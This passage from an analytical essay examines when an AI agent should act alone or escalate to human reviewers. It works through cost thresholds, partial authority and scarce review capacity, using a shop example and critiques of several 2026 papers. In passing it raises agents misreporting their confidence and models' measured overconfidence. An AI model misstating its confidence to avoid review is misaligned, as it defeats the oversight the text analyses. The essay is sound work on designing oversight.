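The threshold also depends on whether the expert checks the agent's work or redoes it. In Shaikh's own model, a small language model hands difficult work to a larger one, which starts its own answer and is right with probability q, whatever the smaller one would have done. The smaller model should hand over if its confidence is below q − c/L. If a member of staff redid each change of bank details from scratch, also with a 98% chance of getting it right, the required confidence would drop from 99.9875%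 to 97.99%, and the agent, at 98%, could just about act alone. The threshold drops because a fresh attempt brings its own errors, whereas the shop's reviewers only remove errors from the agent's work. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. They may also be fooled by whatever fooled the agent, such as a convincing forged email, so a catch rate measured on ordinary mistakes could overstate how much fraud they catch.

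Shaikh also considers when a smaller model should hand a question to a larger one. In a simulation, the smaller model was right 60% of the time, the larger one 90%, and each answer took 40 steps. One rule compared only handing over now with finishing alone. It handed over 68% of the questions, mostly at the first step, and got 93.4% right. A rule that also counted the value of waiting for more evidence handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and used less computing. Both rules were more accurate than the larger model alone, but Shaikh warns against reading anything into this, because it happens when the larger model does no worse on hard questions than on easy ones, as in this simulation.

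### A threshold for the delegation envelope

The derivation supplies the required confidence, θ(L), that Armesto and Kolb leave open in their delegation envelope. With the shop's costs,

θ(L) = 1 − c/(rL).

This never falls as severity rises, as they require. The second cut-off, (v − c)/(1 − r), separates the actions the agent should ask about from those it should drop.

Here, p is the chance that at least one of the envelope's four conditions fails. For a supplier order, p can be at most 0.3125%. Split equally, that allows a 0.078% chance of failure for each condition, so the agent must be about 99.92% sure of each one, including that it has understood the task and that its evidence is admissible. If the agent is 99% sure of each condition, p could be as high as 4%, which is far too high for an order but low enough for a small refund.

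Their travel example caps the fare increase at 200. If that increase were the whole loss from a wrong booking, and reviews were as costly and effective as in the shop example, the cap would suit an agent that gets about 3% of bookings wrong. A more accurate agent should have a higher cap. In practice the loss would also include missed meetings, so the right cap for the less accurate agent would probably be below 200.

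Using a single L is a simplification, because failures of different conditions can cause very different losses. An order based on last week's price list may lose the shop a few dollars, while an order it never wanted loses $2,000. The expected loss is then the sum of each failure's probability times its severity, provided that two failures at once do no extra harm. The fourth condition, whether the institution allows the agent's role to take the action, often needs no probability, since software can look it up.

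### Separate minimums or one test

Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, proposes several tests that an action must pass together. Let C be confidence in the decision and I its potential impact, both between 0 and 1. Risk is R = I(1 − C), which is expected loss on a scale without units. Another score measures the authority of the sources, such as whether a regulation is in force and applies in the right place. In Sarker's example, the system may act alone only if

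- confidence is at least 0.75,
- risk is at most 0.10,
- source authority is at least 0.70,
- impact is at most 0.75,
- and the sources fit the jurisdiction and do not conflict.

The first two tests overlap. The risk limit requires a confidence of at least 1 − 0.10/I, where I is impact, and this exceeds the fixed minimum of 0.75 only when impact is above 0.4. At lower impacts the fixed minimum applies, so the system asks for approval in some cases where the expected loss is tiny. When impact is above 0.75, it always asks, however confident it is. An expected-cost test would avoid both behaviors. For example, it would let the agent change bank details without approval at 99.99% confidence, because the expected loss would be $5.

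Scores without units can also make a poor cut-off hard to notice. If impact were the loss divided by $50,000, a supplier order would have an impact of 0.04 and a risk of 0.0012. It would easily pass Sarker's example limits, although its expected loss is almost ten times the shop's cut-off. Sarker says that every organisation must calibrate the numbers, and the shop would have to set its limit on risk at 0.000125.

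Rules with separate triggers can send too many actions for review or too few. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent escalate if its confidence is too low, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. An owner who counts refunds as irreversible would then review all 800 a day and lose $3,744 by doing so. A change of bank details is reversible and spends nothing, so with a confidence minimum of 95%, the agent would make all 20 changes without review, which would cost the shop $15,900 a day more than reviewing them.

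Sarker tested the enterprise policy on 200 simulated sets of 10,000 decisions, comparing it with a policy that automated the same share of cases, about 44%, but chose them by the model's confidence alone. Sarker's policy reduced the error rate among automated cases from 12.3% to 8.8% and expected harm by 38.5%. But it used the exact probabilities that generated the errors, while the other policy used only one of the factors that determined them. Sarker did not compare the enterprise policy with a single limit on R. For any given number of automated cases, choosing those with the lowest R minimises expected harm by definition, so in this simulation separate minimums could at best equal the single limit.

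The case for separate minimums is stronger when p is unreliable. A legal answer based on a repealed rule can look convincing, and the system's confidence may stay high. If the estimate of p took the source into account, the expected-cost test would catch the problem by itself. For example, an outdated price list that raised the error probability of an order to 10% would raise its expected loss to $200. A minimum for source authority gives protection when the estimate of p leaves out the source. Sarker also treats binding law as a constraint that no benefit can outweigh, which an expected-cost test cannot represent without an infinite L. Hard limits seem best suited to such requirements and to facts that software can check. Using them for ordinary differences in cost mostly adds reviews that cost more than they save.

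Sarker's framework also has a cost rule, which allows an output if the benefit minus the harm exceeds the cost of a review. This is the wrong comparison, because a reviewed order brings the same benefit as an unreviewed one. The benefit matters when deciding whether to act at all, but not when deciding whether to ask first. Even if harm means expected loss, the rule allows a supplier order without review, since $100 − $60 is far more than $5. Yet reviewing the order would raise the shop's net gain from $40 to $83.

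### Errors in the estimated probability

If the shop makes one decision for each of its three kinds of action, those decisions hardly depend on the exact value of p. Reviewing refunds would save money only if their error rate exceeded 15.6%, while reviewing orders saves money unless their error rate falls below 0.31%. Errors in estimating p matter more when the agent estimates it for each case and acts alone on those that look safe.

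Suppose an agent reports 99.99% confidence in some changes of bank details, but only 99% of those changes are right. Acting without approval then has an expected loss of $500, while a review costs $105, so skipping the review wastes $395 per change on average. Now suppose the agent reports 99% confidence in a group of refunds, of which only 90% are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is about nine times as large, but it adds no cost because 90% is still above the 84.4% required to act without approval.

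Acting without a needed review costs an extra rpL − c, which grows with severity. An unnecessary review costs at most c, or $5. Overconfidence is therefore much more expensive than underconfidence when the potential loss is large.

Shaikh proves a general limit on the excess cost of wrong confidence estimates. A wrong estimate changes the decision only if the cut-off lies between the estimate and the true value, so the true value is at least as close to the cut-off as it is to the estimate. The excess cost is therefore at most the average error in confidence multiplied by L, or by rL with the shop's reviewers. An error of one percentage point can cost up to $0.32 on a refund, $16 on an order and $400 on a change of bank details.

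Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, is not enough to prevent this. An agent that reports 98% for every change of bank details is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate which changes are wrong. Shaikh prefers the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if right, 0 if wrong), because it also penalises an agent for ignoring useful information. Even this score is not very sensitive when severity is high. The overconfident reports that waste $395 each would worsen it by only about 0.0001.

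DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how far language models are from the ideal. They asked eight models to make yes-or-no predictions about hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences, and then to choose whether to act on each prediction or escalate. In most runs, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases. From these runs, the researchers worked out each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some models would usually escalate even a certain answer. Model size did not predict the threshold.

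They then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. A model's average can hide large errors on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini's implied confidence averaged 80%, close to its accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

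Explaining the costs helped some models. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the correct cut-off was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, chose correctly in 62.0% of cases, rising to 78.8% when the prompt stated the costs and the model could reason at length. GPT-5-mini improved from 64.7% to 87.1% under similar conditions. Training the Qwen model on worked examples of the calculation brought it close to 100%, as long as the prompt contained the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the same cost ratio chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Models can easily be taught to calculate the threshold, but not to estimate p reliably. The tests also required much less confidence than the 99.9875% needed for bank details, where checking the agent's record takes thousands of cases. Estimating p would be harder still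 if the agent had reasons to misreport its confidence.

Shaikh's simulation shows how a threshold can miss errors of this kind. When 30% of the smaller model's wrong answers produced the same signals as right ones, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The model also requested help on fewer questions, 37% instead of 47%, because the misleading cases looked safe.

### A trial in clinical coding

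In *Prescribing Partnership*, a paper for the UK Academy for Information Systems conference, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026) tested a boundary of this general kind on clinical coding, the translation of medical records into standard codes, using a customised language model. Their framework sets the boundary by the model's uncertainty and how critical the task is. It first derives a threshold from decision theory, then adjusts it by Q-learning, which learns the long-run value of each choice from feedback.

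The combined human-AI system achieved an F1 score of 0.82, against 0.74 for the comparison. F1 combines the share of assigned codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the system finds. Effort fell by 45% and cognitive burden by 37%. The best threshold was 0.75, and Q-learning converged on about 0.72.

The results suggest that a boundary can save work without lowering quality, at least in one task with one model. They are weaker evidence that the boundary was in the right place for the most serious errors, because F1 weights harmless and dangerous wrong codes equally. The threshold is also specific to its setting. If the 0.75 threshold is a required confidence, the cost formula gives it only when an error costs four times c/r. In the shop, such an error would cost $25, less than one wrong refund.

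## Granting part of the authority instead of all or none

Under the cost rule, the agent has either full authority over an action or none. Other models use a degree of authority *a* between 0 and 1. A stock order can be set partway between two proposals, but most other actions need a different interpretation of *a*, and the choice affects how much the shop can lose.

### What a = 0.4 can mean

The easiest case is a portfolio. If an agent recommends holding 60% of a fund in shares and the firm's existing model recommends 30%, giving the agent a weight of a = 0.4 results in 42%. The average is a usable portfolio, and it automatically meets some safety limits that both recommendations meet. For example, if neither recommendation puts more than 10% of the fund into one asset, no average of them does.

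This works because the permitted portfolios form a convex set, meaning that every point on a straight line between two permitted points is also permitted. Many sets of safe actions are not convex. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) studied machines such as powered wheelchairs that follow a weighted average of the user's and the computer's commands, and pointed out that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. If the user steers left around a pillar and the computer steers right, the average path may hit the pillar. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen.

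Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) note in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* that such averaging is still one of the most widely used methods. They enforce safety after the blend, with a filter that looks for a safe movement close to the blended command. In simulations and a virtual-reality study with ten participants, the filter reduced the time a robot arm spent too close to obstacles. The shop would need a similar check. Suppose a supplier accepts only orders of 200 units or more. If the agent proposes 250 units and the standing order is for none, a = 0.4 produces an order for 100, which the supplier will refuse.

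An action such as deleting a file cannot be partly done. For such actions, a can be read as a probability, so that when a = 0.4 the agent acts alone 40% of the time and escalates otherwise. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) treats switching control between human and machine as a special case of blending, and makes both parties' commands random so that the blend is always well defined. The weighted average then applies to probabilities, so the agent never has to carry out part of an action. Each random draw should cover a whole job, because an agent that drew again at every step might pay for goods under its own plan and then fail to record them under the other one.

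The number can also be a spending limit, expressed as a fraction of some full amount, or a share of tasks. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) defines authority as the fraction or weight of a class of tasks that the delegated system may handle. In the shop, the four readings of a = 0.4 have quite different effects.

| Reading | 180 supplier orders | 20 changes of bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | Each order lies 40% of the way from the standing order to the agent's proposal | No meaning |
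| Probability of acting alone | On average, 72 go out without review and 108 with it | On average, 8 happen without review and 12 with it |
| Spending limit | The agent may spend $2,000 per order, if full authority would be $5,000 | No restriction, because a change spends nothing |
| Share of tasks | The agent handles 72 and staff handle 108 | The agent handles 8 and staff handle 12 |

Azevedo separates the share of tasks delegated to the agent from the share of outputs that people review, so some of the agent's 72 orders could still go to a reviewer. The choice of those 72 also matters, because Azevedo warns that a principal who is free to choose the tasks can meet a quality target by delegating only a small subset that the agent does well.

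### When a fraction is worth granting

Under the probability reading, a supplier order is worth a × $40 + (1 − a) × $83 on average. At a = 0.4 that is $65.80, compared with $83 when every order is reviewed. A change of bank details would lose $123 on average, although it earns $195 when a reviewer always checks it. Both formulas are straight lines in a, so for an action with fixed costs, partial authority can never beat the better of full authority and none. Random checks may still be useful for measuring the agent's error rate, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

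A fraction can be best when some cost rises more than proportionally with a. One such cost is harm that compounds as more actions go unreviewed. Azevedo assumes another, a quadratic cost of oversight, because with a linear cost the model would select whole classes of tasks, as in a knapsack problem. Blended quantities often have such costs too, since doubling an order's departure from the usual amount may well more than double the harm.

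### Safe Bilevel Delegation

Safe Bilevel Delegation, a framework Sun published in 2026, is designed to learn how much authority each situation calls for. It evaluates a delegation policy π by a safety loss S(π), which penalises unsafe decisions, and an efficiency loss E(π), which penalises poor task performance. A neural network maps the current state s to a weight λ(s) between 0 and 1, which sets how much safety should count. The policy chooses a sub-agent and its degree of authority a.

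The inner problem takes the weights as given and looks for the policy that minimises the average of

λ(s) S(π) + (1 − λ(s)) E(π), subject to P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ in every state,

where δ is the tolerated probability of an unsafe decision. The outer problem then adjusts the network that sets the weights. In Sun's algorithm it does so by minimising the same weighted loss on a fresh batch of tasks, using the policy that the inner problem has just found. The two problems alternate until training ends.

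Sun's main theorem states that a higher weight on safety never makes the resulting policy less safe. One of its assumptions is that the safety loss at the inner optimum never rises as λ rises, which is nearly the conclusion itself. A standard exchange argument can replace that assumption for average safety, at least when one weight applies throughout. Let π₁ be the best policy at weight λ₁ and π₂ the best at a higher weight λ₂, and write S₁, E₁, S₂ and E₂ for their losses. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

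λ₁S₁ + (1 − λ₁)E₁ ≤ λ₁S₂ + (1 − λ₁)E₂

λ₂S₂ + (1 − λ₂)E₂ ≤ λ₂S₁ + (1 − λ₂)E₁

Multiply the first line by (1 − λ₂) and the second by (1 − λ₁), then add them. The efficiency losses cancel, which leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(S₂ − S₁) ≤ 0.

Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, S₂ cannot exceed S₁. This holds for losses of any shape, as long as both policies are optimal and come from the same permitted set.

Sun makes the stronger claim that P(safe) never falls in any state. That follows if the policy can treat each state separately and the safety loss depends only on P(safe). A neural network usually shares its parameters across states, so a change that makes supplier orders safer could make refunds less safe while the average still improves.

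A further theorem bounds how fast gradient descent solves the inner problem. If the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, each step shrinks the upper bound on the squared distance from the best policy by a constant factor, which depends on the ratio of the greatest curvature to the least. Sun considers 50 steps enough and suggests a ratio of roughly 10 to 100. After 50 steps, the bound is about 0.5% of the initial squared distance at a ratio of 10, but about 60% at a ratio of 100. The curvature assumption is also doubtful. When a is the probability of acting alone, the expected loss is linear in a and so has no curvature, and the loss of a deep network may curve downwards in places.

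### Whether the learned weight rises with risk

Sun also concludes that the learned weight on safety increases with the risk of the situation, so the system automatically becomes more cautious. The monotonicity theorem cannot establish this, because it describes how the policy changes when the weight increases, not which weight solves the outer problem.

A check not included in Sun's paper points the other way. For any fixed policy, the weighted loss is a straight line in λ. The inner problem picks the lowest of these lines at each λ. The lower edge of a set of lines is concave, so it can have a peak in the middle but never a dip, and its lowest point lies at λ = 0 or λ = 1. If the network can set the weight freely in each state, the outer problem pushes the weight towards one of these extremes.

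An example with two possible responses to a request to change bank details shows the effect. The losses below are invented and have no units. A suspicious request is three times as likely to be wrong as an ordinary one, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors in both kinds of request.

| Response | Safety loss, ordinary request | Safety loss, suspicious request | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
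| Ask first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For an ordinary request, the lowest weighted loss is 0.20 at λ = 0, 0.25 at λ = 0.5 and 0.10 at λ = 1. The solution to the outer problem is therefore λ = 1, and the agent asks. For a suspicious request, the losses are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30, so the extra risk moves the solution to λ = 0, which puts no weight on safety, and the agent acts alone.

This happens because putting the weight on whichever goal is easier to achieve can lower the outer problem's loss. Danger makes safety harder to achieve, so it can reduce the weight on safety. Sun's appendix gives the slope of the minimised loss as S, which is never negative, but the correct slope is S − E. The appendix's slope would not support the claim either, because a loss that never falls as λ rises is lowest at λ = 0.

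Training might stop before the weight reaches an extreme. The constraint on P(safe), or the cap that Sun's algorithm places on a in high-risk states, could also forbid the agent to act alone on suspicious requests. But then the caution comes from preset limits, and the learned weight adds nothing. An outer objective that does not contain λ, such as the expected cost in dollars of the resulting decisions, would avoid the problem.

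### A limit on how often, with no limit on how much

The constraint also has a weakness, because it counts unsafe decisions without considering how much each one costs. Suppose the shop treats every wrong action as unsafe and uses Sun's default tolerance of δ = 5%. The agent's error rates are 1% for refunds, 3% for orders and 2% for bank details, so it could act without review in every category and still satisfy the constraint, with an expected loss of $31,120 a day. At a tolerance of 2.5%, the constraint would require more oversight of orders but not of bank details, even though a wrong change of bank details costs 25 times as much as a wrong order.

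A separate tolerance for each kind of action would fix this. The cost rule already supplies one for bank details, where it lets the agent act alone only if its error probability is at most 0.0125%. But with such tolerances, the constraint would determine most of the decisions, and the owner would have to estimate severity to set them.

Sun's first version reports no experiments, although it states that convergence occurred "empirically across all three domains". It describes planned tests on intensive-care records, share prices and records of pupils' exercises, and leaves the results to a later revision. Sun would consider the framework falsified in a domain if, for example, removing the outer problem changed the main performance measure by less than 1%. Another planned test, of whether λ rises with the severity of a patient's illness, could expose the problem with the outer objective.

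Other parts of the plan favour the framework. In the medical test, a decision counts as unsafe if it conflicts with a recorded allergy or if *a* exceeds 0.70 for a severely ill patient. Sun's algorithm can meet the second condition just by capping *a*, while some of the methods it will be compared with have no safety mechanism. The test also estimates severity from the patient's total time in intensive care, which is not yet known when a treatment is chosen.

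### A Bayesian policy for blending recommendations

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority explicitly as a blend. The organisation has an AI recommendation, u_AI, and a reference recommendation from a process it has validated independently, u_ref. It carries out

u = a × u_AI + (1 − a) × u_ref.

The application is portfolio management, and Dixon proves that the blend stays within the approved decisions if these form a convex set.

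To choose a, the organisation keeps track of hidden conditions that it cannot observe directly, such as whether the market is calm or in crisis. At each step it starts from its earlier beliefs, allows for the chance that conditions have changed, and updates by Bayes' rule using probabilities supplied by the AI system. Dixon then summarises the danger of relying on the AI in a measure called Belief-at-Risk:

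BaR = H × (1 + D) × C.

H is the Shannon entropy of the beliefs, scaled to between 0 and 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old beliefs, which measures how far the beliefs have moved since the previous step. C is the expected loss, averaged over the possible conditions.

Because the three are multiplied, Belief-at-Risk falls to zero when a crisis is certain and no uncertainty remains. Suppose a crisis would cost 100 and calm would cost nothing, and that beliefs have been steady, so D = 0. Belief-at-Risk is 50 when the probability of a crisis is 50%, about 62 at 70%, and only 8 at 99%. An organisation certain of disaster would therefore face no Belief-at-Risk penalty for delegating, though a separate penalty for operational risk may still restrain it. Dixon's earlier paper, *Belief at Risk* (2026), defines agentic risk as a loss measure that is sensitive to the tail,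 and Dixon allows that other measures could replace the simple product.

The policy seeks the highest long-run total, with later periods discounted, of a governance utility:

expected return − w₁ × operational risk − w₂ × a × BaR − w₃ × (distance from u_ref)² − w₄ × cost of intervention.

The weights w₁ to w₄ express the organisation's priorities. Belief-at-Risk is multiplied by a, so uncertainty costs nothing unless the AI has some authority. The squared term is what makes a fraction attractive. Consider a single period and leave out operational risk and intervention costs. Let G be the extra return from following the AI completely, B the Belief-at-Risk penalty at full authority and M the distance penalty at full authority. The utility gained over the reference is a(G − B) − a²M, which is highest at

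a = (G − B)/(2M),

or at the nearer end if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. With G = $400, B = $200 and M = $250, the best degree of authority is 0.4. If the action cannot be blended and a is a probability, the expected distance penalty is aM instead of a²M. Full authority would then be worth $50 less than none, so the best choice is a = 0.

### Responses to risk and to reported confidence

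Dixon proves that the best degree of authority, a, never rises when Belief-at-Risk (BaR) rises and everything else stays fixed. Increasing a adds w₂ × (the increase in a) × BaR to the penalty, so the increase becomes less attractive as BaR grows. The theorem assumes that effects on later periods do not outweigh this effect. They might, for example, if the organisation learns most from letting the AI act in uncertain times.

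Holding everything else fixed includes holding the current beliefs fixed, because they are part of the state. Those beliefs determine both H and C, so if the losses also stay the same, only D can change. The theorem therefore applies when beliefs have moved more sharply to reach the same point. It does not prove that authority falls when a crisis becomes more likely, because that would change the beliefs.

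Another theorem shows that the best value of a stays the same when an AI system's reported confidence changes but the beliefs, recommendations, rewards and expected future do not. This is true almost by definition, since confidence appears nowhere else in the calculation. In a replay of historical market data, Dixon varied the reported confidence from 0.03 to 0.23, and a remained at 0.761. This confirms that the software follows the equations, but not that the policy can withstand an overconfident AI.

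Overconfidence can also enter through the probabilities the AI supplies for Bayes' rule. In the crisis example, suppose the organisation starts at 50%. If the AI puts the probability of calm at 70%, Belief-at-Risk is about 29. If the AI reports 99% on the same evidence, Belief-at-Risk falls to about 0.1 and the penalty for delegating almost disappears. The policy also tracks the AI's past reliability, which could correct such exaggeration over time, but the theorem on reported confidence does not protect against it.

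Dixon also tested whether authority grows with the quality of the evidence. In the historical replay, he gradually moved the AI's outputs from a deliberately degraded version back to the original. The average authority, a, rose from 0.262 to 0.761, as the model predicts. But the added authority went to recommendations that hurt the portfolio, whose Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon cautions that these alterations do not directly measure forecasting skill.

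### Comparison with five simpler policies

Dixon compared the policy with five alternatives in simulated markets:

- static delegation, which keeps a fixed,
- a threshold on the AI's reported confidence,
- a rule based only on past reliability,
- Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls decisions towards the reference,
- a rule modelled on SR 11-7, the US banking regulators' guidance on model risk.

All six policies received the same beliefs and recommendations. Dixon ran 100 simulations for each level of AI quality and scored every policy by the same governance utility.

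| AI quality | Best policy | Utility | Runner-up | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistently poor | Bayesian shrinkage | −0.0016 | Dixon's policy | −0.0022 |
| Fragile | Dixon's policy | 0.0482 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0389 |
| Improving | Dixon's policy | 0.0557 | SR 11-7 style | 0.0077 |
| High | Dixon's policy | 0.0472 | SR 11-7 style | −0.0042 |

When the AI is always poor, there is little to learn about it, and quickly falling back on the reference is enough. Dixon concludes that the more elaborate policy is worth its complexity only where the AI's quality is uncertain or changing.

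The scoring strongly favours that policy, because it plans to maximise the kind of utility Dixon uses to judge all six policies. No policy could outscore a perfect planner on average, so its slightly lower score when the AI is poor probably reflects approximations in the planning. The comparison is still useful to an organisation that accepts the utility and its weights, because the gaps in score estimate how much utility it would lose by using a simpler rule. The ranking could easily change for an organisation with other priorities.

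Dixon's policy and the confidence threshold both had an average rank of 3.00 out of six on the Sharpe ratio, which excludes the governance penalties. Dixon's policy leads overall because its average rank on governance utility was 1.25, compared with 4.25 for the confidence threshold. A more demanding test would first tune each simple rule to the same utility, then compare all six on measures that none of them was tuned for.

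A separate set of 500 simulations per scenario does give investment results, as average annual growth rates, but only in comparison with the two extremes of following the reference and following the AI.

| AI quality | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

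The policy's benefit is clearest when the AI is fragile. Its largest fall from a peak averaged 12.5%, against 34.8% for the AI alone, although the reference did slightly better at 11.8%. The policy's growth advantage over the reference in that scenario is too small to be conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval for the policy's growth runs from 5.0% to 6.3%. With a perfect AI, caution reduced growth by 2.8 percentage points a year. How much growth to give up depends largely on the weight given to Belief-at-Risk, which each organisation has to choose for itself. In the historical replay, raising this weight from 0.5 to 2.5 lowered the average a from 0.746 to 0.539.

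## Sharing out limited human review

The cost rule sends 200 of the shop's 1,000 daily actions to a reviewer: all 180 supplier orders and all 20 changes of bank details. At five minutes each, that is almost 17 hours of work. If the shop has one reviewer working an eight-hour day, its review capacity K is 96 actions, less than half the number the rule sends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, says that one way systems of agents fail is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene.

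### Ranking the actions and pricing a review

The loss that a review prevents, rpL, is $800 for a change of bank details, $48 for a supplier order and $0.32 for a small refund. Every review takes the same time, so the reviewer prevents the most loss by reviewing the actions with the highest rpL first. The 96 reviews cover all 20 changes of bank details and 76 supplier orders, leaving 104 orders unreviewed.

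The same reasoning puts a price on a review slot. Let xᵢ be 1 if action i gets a review and 0 if it doesn't. If unreviewed actions simply run, the shop should maximise

Σ xᵢ(rpᵢLᵢ − c), subject to Σ xᵢ ≤ K.

Now charge every review an extra price μ for the slot it takes up. An action deserves a review only if rpL − c is at least μ, which means

pL ≥ (c + μ)/r.

When reviewers have time to spare, μ is zero and the cut-off is c/r, as before. When they don't, μ rises until demand for reviews falls to K. In the shop, a 97th review would go to an order and gain $48 − $5 = $43. So μ is $43, and the cut-off rises from $6.25 to $60, which equals the expected loss on an order. The reviewer has no reason to prefer one order to another, because the shop assigns them all the same p and L.

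The slot price is also the value of extra capacity. A second reviewer on the same pay could check another 96 orders, which would add $4,128 a day after wages. A shop with these figures should hire one, and the rest of the problem applies only until it does.

Knowing which cases are risky is more useful when reviewers are scarce. Suppose half the orders have a 5% probability of error and the other half 1%. With enough reviewers, every order is worth reviewing, since the expected losses of $100 and $20 both exceed the $6.25 threshold. With only 76 reviews a day, choosing orders at random prevents $3,648 in daily losses, while choosing from the risky half prevents $6,080.

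Ranking by rpL has one flaw. It assumes that an action without a review will run, but the shop would drop an unreviewed change of bank details, because the change loses $600 on average. A review of one therefore gains $195 and not $795. In general, a review gains the smaller of two amounts:

rpL − c, and v − c − (1 − r)pL.

The first applies if the action would otherwise run and the second if it would not. Bank details still come first here, since $195 is more than $43, but the ranking can change. Suppose checking them meant phoning the supplier, which took 30 minutes at the same hourly cost and caught the same share of errors. A call would prevent about $27 of losses per minute, against $10 for reviewing an order, so it would still rank first by losses prevented. But its gain would be only $170, or less than $6 a minute, while reviewing an order gains almost $9 a minute. The reviewer should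 then spend the whole day on orders, and the agent should stop changing bank details.

### Releasing or holding the rest

The owner still has to decide what to do with the 104 orders. A rule that minimises expected cost lets them run, because each is worth $100 and has an expected loss of $60. A cautious rule holds every action that should have been reviewed, which forgoes an expected net gain of $4,160 a day.

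| Rule | Bank details, per day | Orders, per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough reviewers for all 200 | $3,900 | $14,940 | $18,840 |
| 96 reviews, release the rest | $3,900 | $10,468 | $14,368 |
| 96 reviews, hold the rest | $3,900 | $6,308 | $10,208 |

When work arrives steadily, holding an order has much the same effect as refusing it. If 200 actions arrive each day and the reviewer gets through 96, the backlog grows by 104 a day.

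The case for releasing the orders depends on how well the owner knows p. An unreviewed order is profitable on average only if its error probability is below 5%, and the estimate is 3%. If the true figure were 6%, releasing the 104 orders would lose an average of $2,080 a day. As with bank details, errors with a common cause are another reason for caution. If the errors came from a bad price list that spoiled all 104 orders at once, the shop would lose $197,600 on one day in 33 and earn $10,400 on each of the others. The average gain would still be $4,160 a day, but a small shop might not survive the loss.

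An owner can also take a middle course by capping the unreviewed exposure, which is the total expected loss from actions that run without review. The refunds already account for $320 a day of this exposure. With a cap of $2,000, the agent could release 28 of the orders and would hold the other 76.

### Azevedo's allocation

Azevedo approaches scarcity from the other side, by asking how much of each class of task to delegate when oversight is expensive. Let σ be the agent's success rate in a class (1 − p in the terms used so far) and a the fraction of that class that the agent may handle. The problem, simplified from an integral over tasks and time, is to minimise

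Σ a²/√(σ(1 − σ)), subject to an average aσ of at least the target quality.

The squared term is the quadratic cost of oversight mentioned earlier. The weight 1/√(σ(1 − σ)) is the square root of the Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sharply results distinguish one success rate from another close to it. Setting the derivative to zero with a Lagrange multiplier λ gives

a = (λ/2) × σ√(σ(1 − σ)),

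where λ is just large enough to meet the target. A separate ceiling, based on the agent's record, limits a in each class.

The allocation peaks at σ = 0.75, with consequences that few principals would expect.

| Success rate | Share delegated, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 97% (supplier orders) | 51% |
| 98% (bank details) | 42% |
| 99% (small refunds) | 30% |

An agent that is right 99% of the time gets less than a third as much work as one that is right 75% of the time, and less than half as much as one that is right 50% of the time. The formula does not include severity, so in the shop the agent would handle a larger fraction of the bank details than of the refunds.

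The Fisher weight causes this. It is 2.3 at a success rate of 75% and 10 at 99%, so the objective treats the 99% agent's work as more than four times as burdensome to oversee as the 75% agent's. Fisher information is high near 99% because a few extra errors are enough to show that the success rate has fallen. That makes the results more informative, but it is not obvious why it should make oversight more burdensome. Without the weight, *a* would be proportional to σ, and the most reliable agent would get the most work.

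Azevedo says that *a* falls for the most reliable agents because review rarely finds errors in their work. This is a good reason to review those agents less, but *a* is the share of work delegated, not the share reviewed. If *a* were review effort instead, the explanation would hold, but the constraint would wrongly count only reviewed work as delivered.

A companion rule for choosing what to review has a similar problem. It gives priority to the highest Fisher information, 1/(σ(1 − σ)), which is lowest at σ = 0.5, where outcomes are most uncertain. Azevedo, however, describes the rule as concentrating on the most uncertain outcomes. Taken literally, the rule would use all 96 of the shop's reviews on refunds and prevent about $31 of losses a day.

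Azevedo's formula for the minimum amount of review is more useful. If people check a fraction k of outputs, chosen at random, the share that ends up correct is σ + (1 − σ)rk. To reach a target quality q they need

k ≥ (q − σ)/((1 − σ)r).

With a target of 0.80, a success rate of 0.55 and a catch rate of 0.65, k is 0.25/0.2925, so people must review about 85% of outputs. A result above 100% means that no amount of review can meet the target. With these success and catch rates, the highest possible quality is about 84%, reached when people review every output. The formula does not quite fit the allocation, whose constraint counts only outputs that succeed without correction. Under that constraint, an agent with a success rate of 0.55 in every class could never meet a target of 0.80, even with a = 1.

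Staff would have to review 83% of the shop's orders, or 150 a day, for 99% of all orders to be right. With the 76 reviews available, 98.0% are right. A principal who can pick out the riskier orders needs fewer reviews than the formula requires. The formula counts every error equally, so a principal who cares about money needs a different one.

In Azevedo's simulations, a shortage of review capacity lowered quality by 0.106, about three times as much as the next worst problem, an agent that drifts adversarially (0.035). Azevedo has no data from a working deployment and presents the simulations as internal checks, because the simulator shares the theory's assumptions.

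### Shorter reviews in a longer queue

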